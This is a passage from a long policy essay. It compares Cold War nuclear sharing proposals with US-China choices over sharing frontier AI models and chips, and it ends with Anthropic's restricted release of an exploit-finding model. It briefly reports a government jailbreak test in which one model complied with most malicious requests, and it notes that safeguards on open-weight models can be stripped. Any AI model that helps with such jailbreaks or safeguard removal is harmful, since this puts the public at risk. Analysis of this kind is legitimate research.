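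The Soviet position shifted that autumn, as the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using documents from Stalin's files. A Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these bodies would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the dispute over punishment remained.

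At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

A better schedule might still not have produced an agreement. Holloway doubts that Stalin thought one was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Washington also had a reason to keep its bombs that was unrelated to inspection. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the United States was rapidly demobilizing its conventional forces and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. Even a perfectly enforced ban would have left the Soviet Union with the stronger army in Europe, much as the arms embargo on Yugoslavia favored the Serbs.

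### How the Soviet Union caught up

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had been receiving stolen British and American research since 1943. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was largely a copy of that design.

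The stolen papers were useless without people who could understand them. A Wilson Center study of the espionage says that Kurchatov, sometimes with close colleagues, drew up the requests for technical information. Only he and, from August 1945, the other members of the project's technical council could judge what came back. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium, build reactors and check the results itself. Holloway estimated that it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so espionage probably saved two or three years.

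Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, each side would have learned a great deal about the other. Instead, Moscow learned about the American program through espionage, while Washington's spying revealed nothing about the Soviet one. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

That ignorance may have reduced the pressure to launch a preventive war, because American leaders thought they had more time than they did. They had other reasons not to attack. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. After the surprise of 1949, Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb within five months.

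### Was the American monopoly dangerous?

Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, began passing secrets to the Soviets in late 1944, around his 19th birthday. In the 1990s, after the United States had published the decoded Soviet cables that exposed him, he said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, especially if a postwar depression turned the country in a dangerous direction. He suggested that without a Soviet bomb the United States might have used atomic weapons on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and said that if he had helped to prevent this, he accepted the charge that he had changed the course of history.

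The years of the American nuclear monopoly give his fear only limited support. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman answered with an airlift. But the small American stockpile may have restrained Truman as much as his principles did, and a twenty-year monopoly might have gone very differently.

If Holloway's estimate is right, the spying could have affected events only between 1949 and about 1952. That period includes most of the Korean War, when the United States considered using atomic bombs against Chinese forces. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of bombs and no good way to deliver them to American cities. Fear of a wider war, allied objections and doubts about finding suitable targets probably restrained Truman more than the Soviet arsenal did.

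The early Soviet bomb may also have helped to start that war. Stalin approved the North Korean invasion in the spring of 1950, after refusing requests for one in 1949. According to a Soviet record of his talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, Stalin thought the Americans were less likely to intervene now that the Soviet Union had the bomb. He also gave other reasons, above all the communist victory in China. If the bomb contributed to his decision, any benefit of Hall's help has to be weighed against a war that killed more than two million people.

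The worst crises came later, when both sides had nuclear weapons but were far from equal. During the Berlin crisis of September 1961, a television reporter asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether he might use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History* (Leitenberg, 1995) reports that he said yes, "wherever we feel it necessary to protect our vital interests", and pointed out that the American stockpile was several times the size of the Soviet one.

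A year later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to narrow this gap. American strategic forces went to DEFCON 2, one step short of general war. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* says that neither side ever raised its alert level so high again. The two countries reached rough parity around 1970, so this history fits the view that the climb toward parity was more dangerous than parity. But this is only one rivalry, and the statistical work on pairs of nuclear states can't confirm that view.

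Hall was probably right that a long monopoly carried serious risks. But at 19 he couldn't have known that the United States and the Soviet Union would avoid nuclear war with each other over the next two decades, and they seem to have done so partly by luck.

### What a shield does to deterrence

In March 1983 Reagan announced research into a defense that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The research became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), with much of its planned hardware in space. He acknowledged in the same speech that combining a defense with offensive weapons could look like preparation for an attack. A few days later he told reporters that a future president could offer the same defense to the Soviets.

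A simple model shows why he was right to worry about how the shield would look. Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 1,000 warheads. In a surprise attack, every 100 warheads that land destroy 90 of the other country's warheads before it can fire them. A shield stops 90 percent of incoming warheads.

| Who has a shield | Warheads that hit A in reply if A attacks first | Warheads that hit B in reply if B attacks first |
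|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 10 | 910 |
| Both | 91 | 91 |

With no shields, A's attack leaves B with 100 warheads, all of which reach A when B retaliates. If only A has a shield, ten get through. A full attack by B would still land 100 warheads, so the shield protects A much better against retaliation weakened by A's own attack. A leaky defense can therefore look like part of a plan to strike first, even if its owner only wants protection.

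If both have shields, A's attack lands only 100 warheads and leaves B with 910, of which 91 get through. B's deterrent is almost as strong as it was with no shields. The temptation to strike first in a crisis also nearly disappears, because attacking first reduces the hits a side takes only from 100 to 91, compared with from 1,000 to 100 without shields. On these assumptions, Reagan's idea of two protected rivals was sensible.

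The trouble is getting from the first row of the table to the last.

If A's shield is ready in 1995 and B's in 2000, B spends five years in the middle row. Anticipating this, B might attack before A's shield works. More plausibly, it would build 900 extra warheads to bring its reply back up to 100, which would give A a reason to expand its shield or its own arsenal. Handing over the blueprints in 1995 wouldn't prevent this, because B would still need years to build the system. The two sides would have to deploy together, stage by stage, and would again have to decide who goes first.

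Even if both sides finish their shields, they are safe only if each shield can survive an attack by the other side. Weapons that can destroy missiles in space can probably destroy satellites too. If A could disable B's shield with a surprise attack, the situation would return from the last row of the table to the middle one. In 1985, Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan and the subject of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, set two conditions for deploying a defense. It had to be able to survive an attack, and expanding it had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. The second condition is similar to Jervis's question about matching a rival's dollar.

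McNamara, who had made the Berlin threat in 1961, also came to emphasize the incentive to strike first. In September 1987 he advised the next president to seek arms agreements that would "increase crisis stability", according to Hermann's *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*.

### Geneva and Reykjavik

Reagan made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev when they met in Geneva in November 1985. According to the American record, he said that each side could open its laboratories to the other's experts, and that the United States would share a missile defense if one proved possible. Gorbachev asked why he should believe this when the Americans didn't share their most advanced technology even with their allies.

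Reagan made a more specific offer in a letter of July 1986. Both countries would limit themselves to research, development and testing through 1991. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a defense would have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either side could deploy after giving six months' notice. A country would therefore have to propose sharing and negotiate over it, but not actually share. "Benefits" was also a looser word than "technology", since a country might share some or all of the protection without explaining how the system worked.

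Reagan and Gorbachev came close to an agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986. Under the final American proposal, both countries would keep to the treaty restricting missile defenses for ten years and eliminate all their ballistic missiles during that time. After that, they could deploy defenses. This would have largely solved the transition problem, because neither side would have any ballistic missiles left for the other's defenses to stop. Gorbachev asked why anyone would still need defenses by then. Reagan compared them to gas masks kept after a ban on poison gas.

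Reagan also repeated his offer to share SDI. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously, since the United States wouldn't even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. He said sharing SDI would be a "second American revolution". The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that SDI testing stay in the laboratory for ten years.

Reagan seems to have meant his promise to share the shield, but any deployment would have come years after he left office in January 1989, under presidents and Congresses he couldn't bind. Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, had sharply rejected giving Moscow such advanced technology, so Gorbachev knew that an American election could end the promise. This is a clear case of Fearon's commitment problem. The United States would have strong reason to make the promise while it wanted Soviet consent, but much less reason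 to keep it once the shield worked.

Even delivering the system might not have ended the distrust. An American-built system could have contained hidden flaws, and the Americans would have known better than anyone how to defeat it. Soviet engineers could have reduced that risk by working on the design from the start, but then the United States would have been sharing its most sensitive research with no guarantee of a finished shield. Such early cooperation would have made the American offer easier to believe than a promise to deliver a system in the 1990s.

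In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin took up the idea and proposed a joint global missile defense, which he and President George H. W. Bush agreed to explore. Nothing came of the proposal, although Russia and the United States were by then on much better terms.

### The locks

The United States did give Moscow one valuable nuclear idea, the permissive action link, without asking for anything in return. This lock stops anyone from setting off a weapon without a code from higher command.

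American officials wanted the locks because of their own lax arrangements in Europe, where allied aircraft carried American bombs. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, from 1961, describes a base with two nuclear-armed aircraft inside a fence. Four guards stood outside, and a single American serviceman inside had custody of both weapons. The host country's forces could have taken off with the bombs if they wanted to. By June 1962 the White House had a crash program to fit locks to the weapons in Europe, set out in the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

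That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, gave a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, explaining what the locks were for and, in general terms, how they fitted into the chain of command. Moscow could therefore learn that the United States was installing such locks and thought they were worth the trouble. Some later accounts say that Washington shared the technology itself with the Soviets, but that goes well beyond what McNaughton disclosed, since a public speech couldn't include circuit diagrams or codes.

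In 1971 the two governments signed an agreement that each would maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Soviet weapons eventually had locks too, though it is hard to say how much the American example influenced this, since the Soviet leadership had always kept its warheads under tight control.

The disclosure avoided nearly all the problems that had defeated the larger offers. A lock doesn't change who would win a war, so it doesn't move the bargaining range or give the weaker side a new reason to fight. The Americans were no worse off if the Soviets ignored the idea, and safer if they copied it, because a rogue Soviet launch would have hit American cities. So the United States could go first without trusting anyone. Moscow also had reason to welcome the news because it feared West German forces might get control of American weapons.

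Safety and military power aren't always easy to separate. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may be willing to move them closer to the front or keep more of them ready to fire. Detailed designs for the locks could also reveal something about the weapons themselves, or show an enemy how to disable them.

Sharing an idea requires less trust than sharing a device. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officials worried that American-made locks might contain a hidden switch to turn the weapons off. A Soviet general would have had the same worry about an American missile shield. McNaughton's audience in Moscow could take the idea and build their own locks, so they didn't have to trust American hardware.

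## The United States and China: sharing frontier AI or keeping a lead

Soviet engineers would have needed years to build a missile shield even with the American blueprints. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that its developer can copy at almost no cost, so a country could in principle give a rival its best model the day it was finished. The United States and China build the most advanced models, and the United States is ahead. Some writers want it to share its advantage, and others want it to extend its lead. A third view is that rivals can sabotage any attempt to turn such a lead into dominance, and that this threat could keep the peace.

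### A laboratory with two owners

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for sharing in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. Their first argument is that a country falling behind in a race for a decisive military technology may see a preventive attack on the leader as its last chance to avoid permanent inferiority.

Disarmament would remove that motive, but they think countries would lose too much by giving up frontier AI, because the same models might produce medicines, inventions and wealth. By contrast, a country that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals.

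If the leading country shares its model, the other catches up at once and the leader still has the model. But neither country could rely on the other's promise to share, because the other might secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

Goldstein and Salib therefore want both governments to back a joint laboratory so heavily that it stays the best in the world. It would merge leading companies from the two countries, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, pay the highest salaries and acquire the most computing power. It would turn each base model into an American version and a Chinese one. The governments would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run models rather than train them, about equally. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead, each country would know that it had the best model available. Goldstein and Salib also expect such a laboratory to take more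 care over safety, since it wouldn't be racing anyone.

An argument against disarmament is not enough to justify sharing, because two countries can also agree to slow down, which postpones the benefits of AI without giving them up. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss such an agreement. A slowdown would need inspections, but so would the joint laboratory.

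Goldstein and Salib also say that if both countries had powerful AI, the existing balance of power would survive. That depends on whether AI multiplies existing strength or adds to it. If one military has a strength of 60 and the other 40, and AI doubles both, the ratio stays at 1.5 to one. If AI instead gives each side a new force worth 100, the totals become 160 and 140, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to one. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to become the most important military technology in the world, which sounds more like the second case. Equal access would then push the rivals toward parity, and in the bargaining model parity is safe only if the existing division of benefits is about even. China claims Taiwan but doesn't govern it, so parity might give China a stronger reason to press that claim.

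### Secret projects, theft and military skill

The joint laboratory would make a secret project easier in one respect, because each government would receive the latest shared model and a hidden team at home could build on it. The arrangement guarantees that neither country falls far behind the shared model, but it doesn't stop either from getting ahead of it. To make a secret lead unlikely, both governments would have to put most of their computing power into the laboratory and check that the other had done the same. Large data centers are easier to find than a secret model, so this would be better than a promise alone, but it would still require a lot of inspection.

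Researchers would also carry ideas home. Goldstein and Salib see this as a benefit, because leaks between the two rivals help both keep up. But the leaks help both only if ideas flow in both directions, and a government could tell its researchers to learn everything they can and contribute little.

Neither owner would need to steal the shared model from the other, but outsiders still would, and they could target the less careful owner. Some involuntary sharing already happens. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models to imitate them. This practice is called distillation. A supporter of the joint laboratory could reply that the United States is losing its lead through such leaks anyway, so it would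 give up less by sharing than it seems. Anthropic concludes instead that the United States should stop the leaks.

Sharing the same models also wouldn't make the two countries' armies equally capable. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. If that is right, a shared model might leave the United States behind. Someone who expects the Pentagon to adopt AI faster would predict the opposite. Neither government could be sure which side was stronger until they fought, and Blainey thought that wars usually begin with this kind of disagreement about relative strength.

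### Half the computing power each

Goldstein and Salib recognize that a model is of little use without the hardware to run it. A country with 10,000 times less inference compute than its rival would run 10,000 times fewer copies of the model. Splitting the hardware requires the biggest sacrifice in their plan, because two countries can use the same model at once but not the same chip.

Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Dividing the combined total equally would take about 45 percent of the American supply and give China about six times what it had. The governments could reduce the American loss by sending new chips to China until the totals matched, but American companies would go without those chips. Private companies own most of this hardware, so the US government would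 have to buy it, seize it or regulate its use.

Many of the chips that run models can also train them, so a country could use its half of the inference compute for a secret training project. The equal split would then supply the hardware for the cheating that the joint laboratory is meant to make pointless. Inspectors would have to know how the chips were being used as well as where they were.

The United States would also be giving up a physical advantage before it knew whether China would keep its side of the deal. The same disagreement over who should go first helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The governments could move chips in small batches, but a country can't easily recover a batch it has already delivered.

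### The case for a lasting lead

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12–24 months ahead of China by 2028. It argues that dictatorships have always needed human enforcers, which limits how much they can repress people, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also expects AI to change the military balance and to speed up research on other weapons and technologies. A long lead would give democracies time to set the rules for AI and to protect their computer systems before China had similar models.

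On safety, Anthropic argues the opposite of Goldstein and Salib. It expects a close race to push companies into releasing models too early and to make governments reluctant to regulate them, and it sees a long lead as the way to prevent this. But American companies also put this pressure on each other, so a lead over China would remove only part of it. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

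Anthropic thinks such a lead is achievable because China is short of chips. It cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Yet in May 2026 it put American models "several months" or more ahead, and it blames the small gap on smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and distillation. If those channels have kept China so close despite such a severe shortage, enforcement would have to be very good to produce a lead of one to two years.

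The company asks for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors' chips, a law against copying its models through distillation, and government promotion of American AI abroad. All three would help its business even if its security arguments were wrong. This is a reason to want support for those arguments from people who don't sell AI models, though not a reason to dismiss them.

Anthropic says an overwhelming American advantage would be a powerful deterrent to aggression. This is Organski's case for preponderance, but it also assumes that the stronger side will behave well. India in 1971 and Azerbaijan in 2023 were much stronger than their rivals, and both attacked. Chinese leaders can't be expected to rely on American restraint for their country's safety.

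### What the United States sells to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it doesn't ban all of them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses case by case for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to score below 21,000 on a measure of processing performance and an independent American laboratory to test samples before export. Exports can't delay orders from American customers or go to military users. Officials still presume they will refuse licenses for more advanced chips.

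The rule also limits China to half as many of each chip as American customers have received. If Nvidia has shipped 200,000 of a chip in the United States, it can send at most 100,000 to China, a third of the two countries' combined total. The bureau says the conditions are meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding America's. The rule deliberately keeps the two countries' shares unequal, which is far from the split that Goldstein and Salib want.

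China has restricted imports of AI chips that the United States has approved for sale. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that Beijing was issuing its own import licenses and that most of each buyer's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, several of which had obtained about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

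The Chinese government wants to depend less on American technology, although Chinese companies are short of computing power. A supplier's offer of access may therefore fail because the recipient fears being cut off later. A government wary of buying American chips would presumably be even warier of a laboratory that needed a continuing supply of them.

In November the United States also restricted chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that these companies had been renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Under the new rule, exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is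 about 570 chips at January's limit of 21,000 units each. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The same rule abolished a special export category for model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The Biden administration had created the category by regulation in its last days, and the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce that regulation. The United States now relies mainly on chip controls, although the Center for American Progress says the government also used export controls in 2026 to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks.

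### When a technology leader refuses to share

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, offer a more general account of when a leader blocks a transfer. In their model, a leader and a laggard each divide their resources between arms ("guns") and everything that people consume ("butter"). The technology is dual-use, so it makes a country better at producing both. With some fixed probability there is peace, and each country keeps its own butter. Otherwise, they use their guns to fight over their combined butter.

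When the leader shares technology with the laggard, there are more civilian goods to fight over, which helps the leader, but both countries also buy more arms, which hurts the leader. The laggard always gains overall. The leader can lose overall if the technological gap is large and peace is unlikely, because a very poor laggard puts most of any improvement into arms.

For example, suppose conflict is certain and each side wins a share of the butter equal to its share of the guns. The leader can produce 100 units in total.

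| Laggard's total production | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Butter the leader ends up with | Butter the laggard ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 10 | 54 | 23 |
| 20 | 29 | 20 | 42 | 29 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the laggard starts at 10, the leader blocks even a complete transfer, because its butter would fall from 54 to 50. If the laggard starts at 20, a complete transfer raises the leader's butter from 42 to 50. But if the laggard could absorb only enough of the technology to reach 40, the leader's butter would fall to 35, so it would refuse. Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, in which a country stays backward because a potential enemy won't help it catch up.

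Peace makes sharing more attractive. With an even chance of peace, the leader facing a laggard at 10 expects 68 units of butter without a transfer and 75 after a full transfer.

In the economic model, sharing an AI model has a different effect from sharing chips. Suppose the leader has 100 units of resources, the laggard has 10 and conflict is certain. If they divide the combined 110 equally, each ends up with about 28 units of butter. The leader loses 26 units of butter by splitting its resources, which is like sharing chips, but only four by sharing its technology, which is like sharing an AI model. Goldstein and Salib's argument that the leader loses almost nothing by sharing applies only to AI models.

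Chinese laboratories are talented and only months behind on models, so by this reasoning the United States might gain from sharing its models. If export controls tighten, the gap in computing power could reach about 11 to one, which is in the range where a leader that expects conflict would block a transfer of chips. American policy roughly fits this pattern, since it guards chips most closely, although American companies don't give away their best models either.

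The model has serious limits here. It covers a single period, so neither side worries about falling further behind, and it fixes the probability of conflict in advance. Camacho and colleagues can therefore show that sharing technology makes both sides arm more, but not whether it makes them more likely to fight.

They also tested the theory on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Compared with other transfers, those from leaders to laggards were less frequent during conflict, when the gap was larger and when the laggard was less able to absorb technology. That fits the theory, but companies also have little reason to seek patents in countries where nobody could copy or buy their inventions.

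### Would the laggard attack?

Goldstein and Salib open with the main objection to a long American lead, which is that it could give China a reason to attack while it still can. In Anthropic's preferred future, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If Chinese leaders expect this delay, and expect the United States to use it to become unbeatable, they have a motive to start a preventive war before that happens. The motive would be stronger if the lead were about to grow quickly than if it had long been stable.

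Nuclear weapons make such a war much less attractive. Under Powell's rule, described earlier, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the surplus from avoiding war. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the surplus is 0.2, and a moderate shift can exceed it. If each would lose 0.45 because the war might go nuclear, the surplus is 0.9, and almost no shift can exceed it. AI would have to make nuclear war survivable for one side before a shift in power could again make bargaining break down this easily.

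Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most important tasks at least as well as a person. In a paper in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even AGI won't allow a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense. Nobody could fully test either in advance, he says, and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, a two-year lead wouldn't give the United States control over China, and China could safely wait.

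But China might not believe it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, and the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were impossible. European leaders in 1914 similarly overestimated the advantage of attacking.

The danger can also come from the country that is ahead. If China were catching up quickly, the United States would worry about losing its advantage, and export controls are a mild way to act on that worry. Four years of these controls haven't led to war, which is reassuring about leads of the present size, but China has never faced a lead that it thought would be permanent.

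### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a stable arrangement that relies partly on the lagging state's ability to attack the leader's AI projects. Hendrycks runs a research group on AI risks, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran a company that supplied data for training AI. They argue that a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then bomb the data centers if those failed. In their account, each side knows this and so doesn't try to dominate. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists.

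The proposal is attractive because neither side has to share a model or trust its rival. Each needs only the ability to wreck the other's project. The proposal also suggests ways to keep sabotage from leading to war, such as stating in advance how each side would respond to particular actions and building data centers away from cities.

The threat works only if the laggard is willing to carry it out. Suppose China would lose 100 units from American dominance and 1,000 from a war, and sabotage succeeds half the time. If the American project has a 10 percent chance of producing dominance, sabotage prevents an average loss of 5, so it makes sense only if the risk of it starting a war is below 0.5 percent. If the project has a 50 percent chance, China would accept a risk of up to 2.5 percent. The threat becomes more believable as the project gets closer to success.

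Outsiders may not know how close it is. Satellite photographs show missile silos but not breakthroughs in training methods, and the same data center may be used to design drugs one month and train a military system the next. A rival might therefore strike a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of this uncertainty, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the problem because competitors in a hurry skimp on safety and security.

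Sabotage may also achieve too little. The leader can restore a damaged model from a backup and train the next one in several places, so an attack that delays it by three months would have to be repeated. It can also bury and hide its data centers and use its own AI to find weaknesses in their software. In the future that Anthropic wants, American defenses against Chinese hacking improve a great deal. This would mostly benefit American security, but it would leave China with bombing as its main means of sabotage, and bombing an American data center is far more likely than hacking one to start a war.

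Mueller identifies three ways a state can prevent such attacks: protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring the rival, for instance by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Reassurance through sharing relates to Goldstein and Salib's argument. A joint laboratory would remove much of the motive for sabotage, since an attacker would damage a project that it partly owned. Limited sharing might also reduce the motive, if the state that was behind expected to receive enough to remain competitive.

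Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that states would try to stop a rival they saw approaching dominance. Whether that threat would deter the rival in time is much less clear. Mutual assured destruction also depends on weapons whose effects nobody doubts, but no state has shown it can reliably stop another's AI project.

### What the governments have discussed

The two governments have agreed on much less than any of these plans would need. Presidents Trump and Xi held a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. According to the nearly identical government statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports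 that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, but reports no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a wider disagreement over international rules. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips also remained unresolved. It is unclear whether the separate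 AI dialogue met that month as planned.

None of the announced agreements from either summit includes sharing models, chips or computing power. The American restrictions on rented chips took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

### Sharing safety methods without sharing models

A channel for incidents and a rule about human involvement are more like the locks on nuclear weapons than the offers to share missile defense, because they could make an accident less likely without changing who would win a war. Several proposals would go further.

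The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping control of AI systems and on alignment, which means getting those systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It says the United States might benefit from publishing even if China doesn't, because an uncontrolled Chinese model could harm Americans too. Its proposal excludes proprietary American technology, and it cites China's history of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

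Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons and the two would exchange some methods for detecting dangerous abilities in models. He admits that testing for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. He considers a method worth giving even to an adversary if, for example, it makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

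That principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to apply it, and the two are hard to separate. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent an accident, but it could also lead a general to let the model control more weapons. Sharing the method might still be worthwhile, because both countries would be less likely to lose control of the models they deploy.

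Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for Chinese promises on safety, because he doubts that a government will do serious safety work as a concession to someone else. Anthropic also supports safety talks but thinks they go best when the United States has a large lead. Beijing may suspect that the talks are a way to preserve that lead. Before the September meeting, Chinese state television called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress recommends starting talks with the same distinction.

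China has also promoted wider access. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and had launched it by September 2026. The Center for American Progress calls the organization Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Xi stressed openness in his opening speech, which many took to mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, and some experts saw this as a hint that China might restrict such models if they became dangerous.

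Open-weight release is in one sense the most equal access possible, since Washington, Beijing and everyone else get the same file. It also requires no promise about future behavior, because the developer can't take the file back. But terrorists and criminals get it too, and they can remove its safeguards. Open release also doesn't relieve the shortage of chips, so the countries with the most computing power can still run the most copies. And a company can release its second-best model while keeping the best, which Anthropic says leading Chinese laboratories have started to do.

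## AI that finds software flaws: unequal access and rapid catch-up

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It gave the model to a chosen group of defenders and left China out. About five months later, anyone could download a Chinese company's model with similar abilities. By comparison, American analysts in 1955 expected Egypt's army to need at least a year just to learn to use its Czech weapons.

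### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't release it to the public. Although it is a general-purpose model, it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Many were zero-days, flaws that a program's developers don't know about.

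Anthropic was more worried about the model using flaws than finding them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into working attacks, known as exploits, and combine these into a complete break-in. They give this as one of the main reasons for restricting the release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the restricted release it describes, lists 11 outside launch partners, all American. They were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It said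 the aim was to give defenders a "head start". Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organizations. In June the US government let Anthropic release a newer model, Mythos 5, to about 100 businesses and federal agencies, according to Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*.

Most of the world's businesses and governments had no direct access to Mythos, but they got some of the benefit. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, customers in Beijing can install the update too, whereas a fighter aircraft given to one side doesn't help the other. Still, the partners had little reason to check software used mainly by Chinese organizations, and Chinese officials couldn't be sure that nobody was using Mythos to look for ways to break into it.

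By September, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It is less clear how much of this depended on exclusive access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. The security company Aisle claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests.

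### "Cyber nuclear weapon"

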